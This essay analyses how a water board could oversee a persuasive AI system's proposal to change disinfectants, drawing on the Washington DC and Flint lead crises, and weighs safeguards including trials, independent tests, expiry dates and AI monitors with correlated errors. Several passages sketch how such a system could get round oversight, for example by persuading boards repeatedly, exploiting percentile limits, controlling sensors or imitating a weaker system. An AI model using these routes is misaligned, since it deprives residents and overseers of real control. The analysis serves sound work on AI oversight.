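Mahran's theory also suggests a way to make progress without adding a higher authority. Two evaluators can together draw distinctions that neither could draw alone, as long as each notices something the other misses. For example, a chemist who tests tap water and a doctor who tests children's blood may find a problem that neither would have understood alone. Adding a third person who sees only what the first two see makes no difference, even if that person is more senior.

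People still have to choose the tests and act on the results, and somebody can always disconnect the time lock. Procedures leave a persuader fewer decisions to influence and make the remaining ones easier to watch.

### Where the chain of approval can end

If every approval needed another body to vouch for it, no approval would count, including those that human institutions gave long before AI. So some approvals must rest on something other than another approval, and people have suggested rights, public acceptance and a continuing power to reverse the decision.

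A patient's right to refuse a drug doesn't need anyone else's authorization. Her refusal ends the chain of authorization, though courts may have to settle unclear cases. But it ends the chain by forbidding an act, and doesn't give a board the permission it wants to do something to her.

Public acceptance could in theory supply permission. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes a sociological view, in which people recognize an authority when its decisions appear to have reasons, an identifiable author and someone who answers for them. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes went further and held that whoever actually keeps order deserves obedience. Most philosophers disagree, and acceptance is an especially weak basis for permission here because a very persuasive system would be good at producing it.

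The power to reverse a decision is more promising. Residents who can stop a project later don't need proof that the board judged it well beforehand. No higher body certifies an electorate, but voters can change their minds at the next election. This only works if people notice that something has gone wrong, have a way to stop it that the system can't block, and act while they can still repair the damage.

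Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Roman Senate appointed dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it within sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the dictatorship worked because dictators belonged to a community that could hold them to its limits, and that later emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. A persuasive system could keep its powers without breaking a time limit by convincing people to renew them each time.

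### A new disinfectant for a city's water

Suppose an AI system runs the waterworks for a city of 500,000 people and asks the water board to let it replace chlorine with chloramine, a related disinfectant that would reduce some harmful by-products. Some of the city's old pipes contain lead, but the system presents a detailed model showing that they will be fine. The residents share mains, so they can't each choose which water to receive.

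Washington, DC made this change in the early 2000s. *Out of Plumb* explains that a change in water chemistry can destabilize the mineral layer that coats lead pipes. More than 4,000 of the Washington homes tested had over 15 parts of lead per billion in their water, the limit above which American utilities must act. A few homes and one school had more than 5,000 parts per billion. According to *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004*, nobody recognized the first rise as a warning because it was small and stayed below the limit. Later testing found that 68 per cent of 6,170 addresses exceeded the limit.

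American water law contains a chain of approval. The *Description of corrosion control treatment requirements* in the eCFR, the online federal code, requires a utility that has to study corrosion to test possible treatments and recommend one. The state must approve it or choose another. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may replace the state's decision if the state missed its deadline, abused its discretion or reached a technically indefensible conclusion. Utilities must also notify the state before a significant change in disinfection, according to the eCFR's *Requirements when making a significant change in disinfection practice*. NRDC's *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead* reports that a trade association is challenging the 2024 lead rule in court.

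Several levels of government failed to protect Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city, then under a state-appointed manager, began using river water to save money. It didn't add phosphate, which helps protect lead pipes. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* reports that residents complained almost immediately, but officials insisted the water was safe, and the mayor drank it on television. Local researchers and some EPA employees raised concerns in early 2015. According to *Addressing Trauma-Informed Principles in Public Health through Training and Practice*, state-led tests had found nothing that required action. In August residents and outside scientists ran their own tests and found lead above the limit, and a local paediatrician found high lead levels in children. The city switched back to its previous water source in October.

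*Perspective on Electrochemical Lead Detection* attributes both crises to failures of incentives and oversight, not to a lack of rules or ways to detect lead. Flint already had authorities above it, but it needed measurements that those authorities didn't control, and people outside government supplied them. The regress argument covers only the bodies above a board, so it leaves out this kind of help.

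### Comparing the safeguards

The water board could judge the system's proposal on its merits, or use other safeguards alongside its own judgement or in place of it.

| Safeguard | In the water case | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | The board considers each proposal | Members can judge independently |
| Advance rules | Legislators fix limits on lead, acidity and doses | They foresaw the danger, and nobody can argue round the limits |
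| Small reversible trial | Engineers test old pipes, then one district | The trial resembles the city, and harm appears early |
| Independent measurement | Outside laboratories test taps and blood | The system doesn't control the samples or results, and people test for the right thing |
| Expiry date | Permission ends after a year | The city can still run the old treatment |
| Right of refusal | Residents can get free filters or bottled water | They know enough to refuse and have a real alternative |

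Case-by-case approval handles unexpected cases best, but it gives a persuasive system a new chance to persuade the board with every application. If a board has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving each harmful proposal and receives 20 of them, it has about a 64 per cent chance of approving at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Advance rules avoid these repeated arguments, but the system can exploit how they measure harm. The American lead limit applies to the 90th percentile of samples. A treatment could therefore meet the limit while leaving one home in ten with dangerous amounts of lead in its water. The current federal rule reduces this problem by making utilities investigate any tested home with more than 10 parts per billion of lead. But after the sampling period ends, a utility may take six months to recommend a remedy, the state another six to approve it, and the utility twelve more to adjust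 the treatment.

A trial can begin without exposing anyone. Federal rules already require some utilities to test treatments on lead pipes taken out of the ground. If those tests go well, the board could try the new disinfectant in one district and give every household a filter. If the disinfectant raised lead above the limit in 10 per cent of homes, testing 50 homes at random would almost certainly reveal at least one of them. If it did so in only 1 per cent, the chance of finding one would be about 40 per cent. A three-month trial would also miss damage that takes a year to appear.

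Independent measurement is the best answer to the worry that overseers must match the system's abilities. A laboratory can measure lead without understanding why the system proposed the new disinfectant. But people usually test only for harms they have thought of. If the treatment released some other poison, perfect lead tests wouldn't reveal it.

If the permission has an expiry date, the system has to persuade the board to continue the treatment, rather than opponents having to persuade the board to stop it. This works only if the city keeps its old equipment and people who can operate it, and if board members are willing to let the permission lapse.

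Stopping the treatment doesn't immediately undo the harm, and some of its effects are irreversible. Adler (2004) reported in *Lead* that Washington's corrective measures would take months to become fully effective. Mantha, Tang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Tracking reduction of water lead levels in two homes* how the EPA and Virginia Tech kept sampling water in Flint until February 2019, more than three years after the city switched back. Lead also impairs children's intellectual development, and changing the water back doesn't undo that.

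A right of refusal protects people only if they know there is something to refuse. In Flint, some residents switched to bottled water, but many kept drinking tap water while officials called it safe. Free filters would help more if residents received them, along with independent test results, before a change to the water supply.

The safeguards work best if they don't share a weak point. Suppose a trial, an outside test and a yearly review would each miss a harmful change 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one harmful change in a thousand. If all three rely on sensors that the system controls, they could all miss a harmful change whenever the sensors are wrong. The board should therefore have different people run each safeguard, and keep the system from choosing those people.

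### Asking a second AI

A board that can't evaluate the system's model might ask another AI to do it. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes an earlier proposal by Etzioni and Etzioni for "AI Guardians", programs that would audit other AI systems and become smarter as those systems did.

Whether this helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Ghanem gives a formula for this, from earlier work on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the first system makes an error in a given situation, and *t* the chance that the second would miss it. Averaged over all situations, the share of cases with an undetected error is:

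average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when both systems tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each fails in 55 per cent of the hardest tenth of cases and 5 per cent of the rest, averaging 10 per cent overall. If their failures were unrelated, they would let an error through in 1 per cent of cases. Because the same cases are hard for both, they let one through in 3.25 per cent. The second system still catches about two-thirds of the first one's errors, but that is well below the 90 per cent its average failure rate suggests.

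Current models tend to make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models like themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are more accurate, and when they have the same developer or underlying architecture. Even a rival company's model may have been trained on much of the same data.

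Using several different models together can still work better than using one. Ghanem describes an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, combining five models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been independent.

The board can test the second system without understanding either one. Ghanem suggests comparing how often the second system misses the first system's errors with how often it misses errors from an unrelated source. If it misses 30 per cent of the first system's errors but only 10 per cent of the others, the two share blind spots. The test assumes the second system isn't deliberately hiding what it finds. Mahran proves that testing behaviour can't expose a system that exactly imitates a weaker one.

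A second AI that only reports that the chloramine plan is safe shifts the board's trust to a new system and to whoever chose it. Like a human opponent, it is more useful if it gives the board something to check. For example, it might report that the trial left out the twelve homes with the oldest pipes. A board member can confirm that by looking at the addresses and sending someone to take samples, whether or not the second system is trustworthy. But if the second system reported no problem, that would prove little, since it might have missed one or concealed it.

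Members who write down their views before a meeting should also do so before they see the AI's advice. Ghanem cites research in which this made people less likely to rely too heavily on such advice. In another experiment, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

No number of AI advisers can settle how much risk from lead the residents should accept in return for fewer disinfection by-products. In Ghanem's account, people decide what the system is for, answer for its actions and can stop it, but they don't have to approve every action. Rost thinks several AI systems with different aims might check one another and so limit the power of each. But if people can't follow the reasoning of any of them, having several doesn't make the decisions easier to justify to the public.

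### Acts that remain unlicensed

These safeguards can support a board's decision when people the system doesn't control can measure the effects, stop the act and repair most of the damage. Releasing mosquitoes that spread through a whole region doesn't meet those conditions. A board could test the insects in cages, and perhaps approve a version that would die out after a few generations. These steps would provide some evidence about the permanent version, but no way to recall it after release.

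Some acts would damage the judgement people need to review them. Suppose the system proposed adding a calming drug to the city's water. The city could measure the dose exactly and stop at any time. But the drug might make residents less inclined to object, so their contentment after a year would be poor evidence that they should renew the permission. The city would need reviewers who hadn't been drinking the water, and they would be deciding for other people.

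The safeguards also do not overcome a patient's refusal. A board could fix the dose of her blood thinner in advance, let the authorization expire after a week and have an independent doctor watch for bleeding. These steps would make the board's judgement more trustworthy, but the board still would not have her permission.
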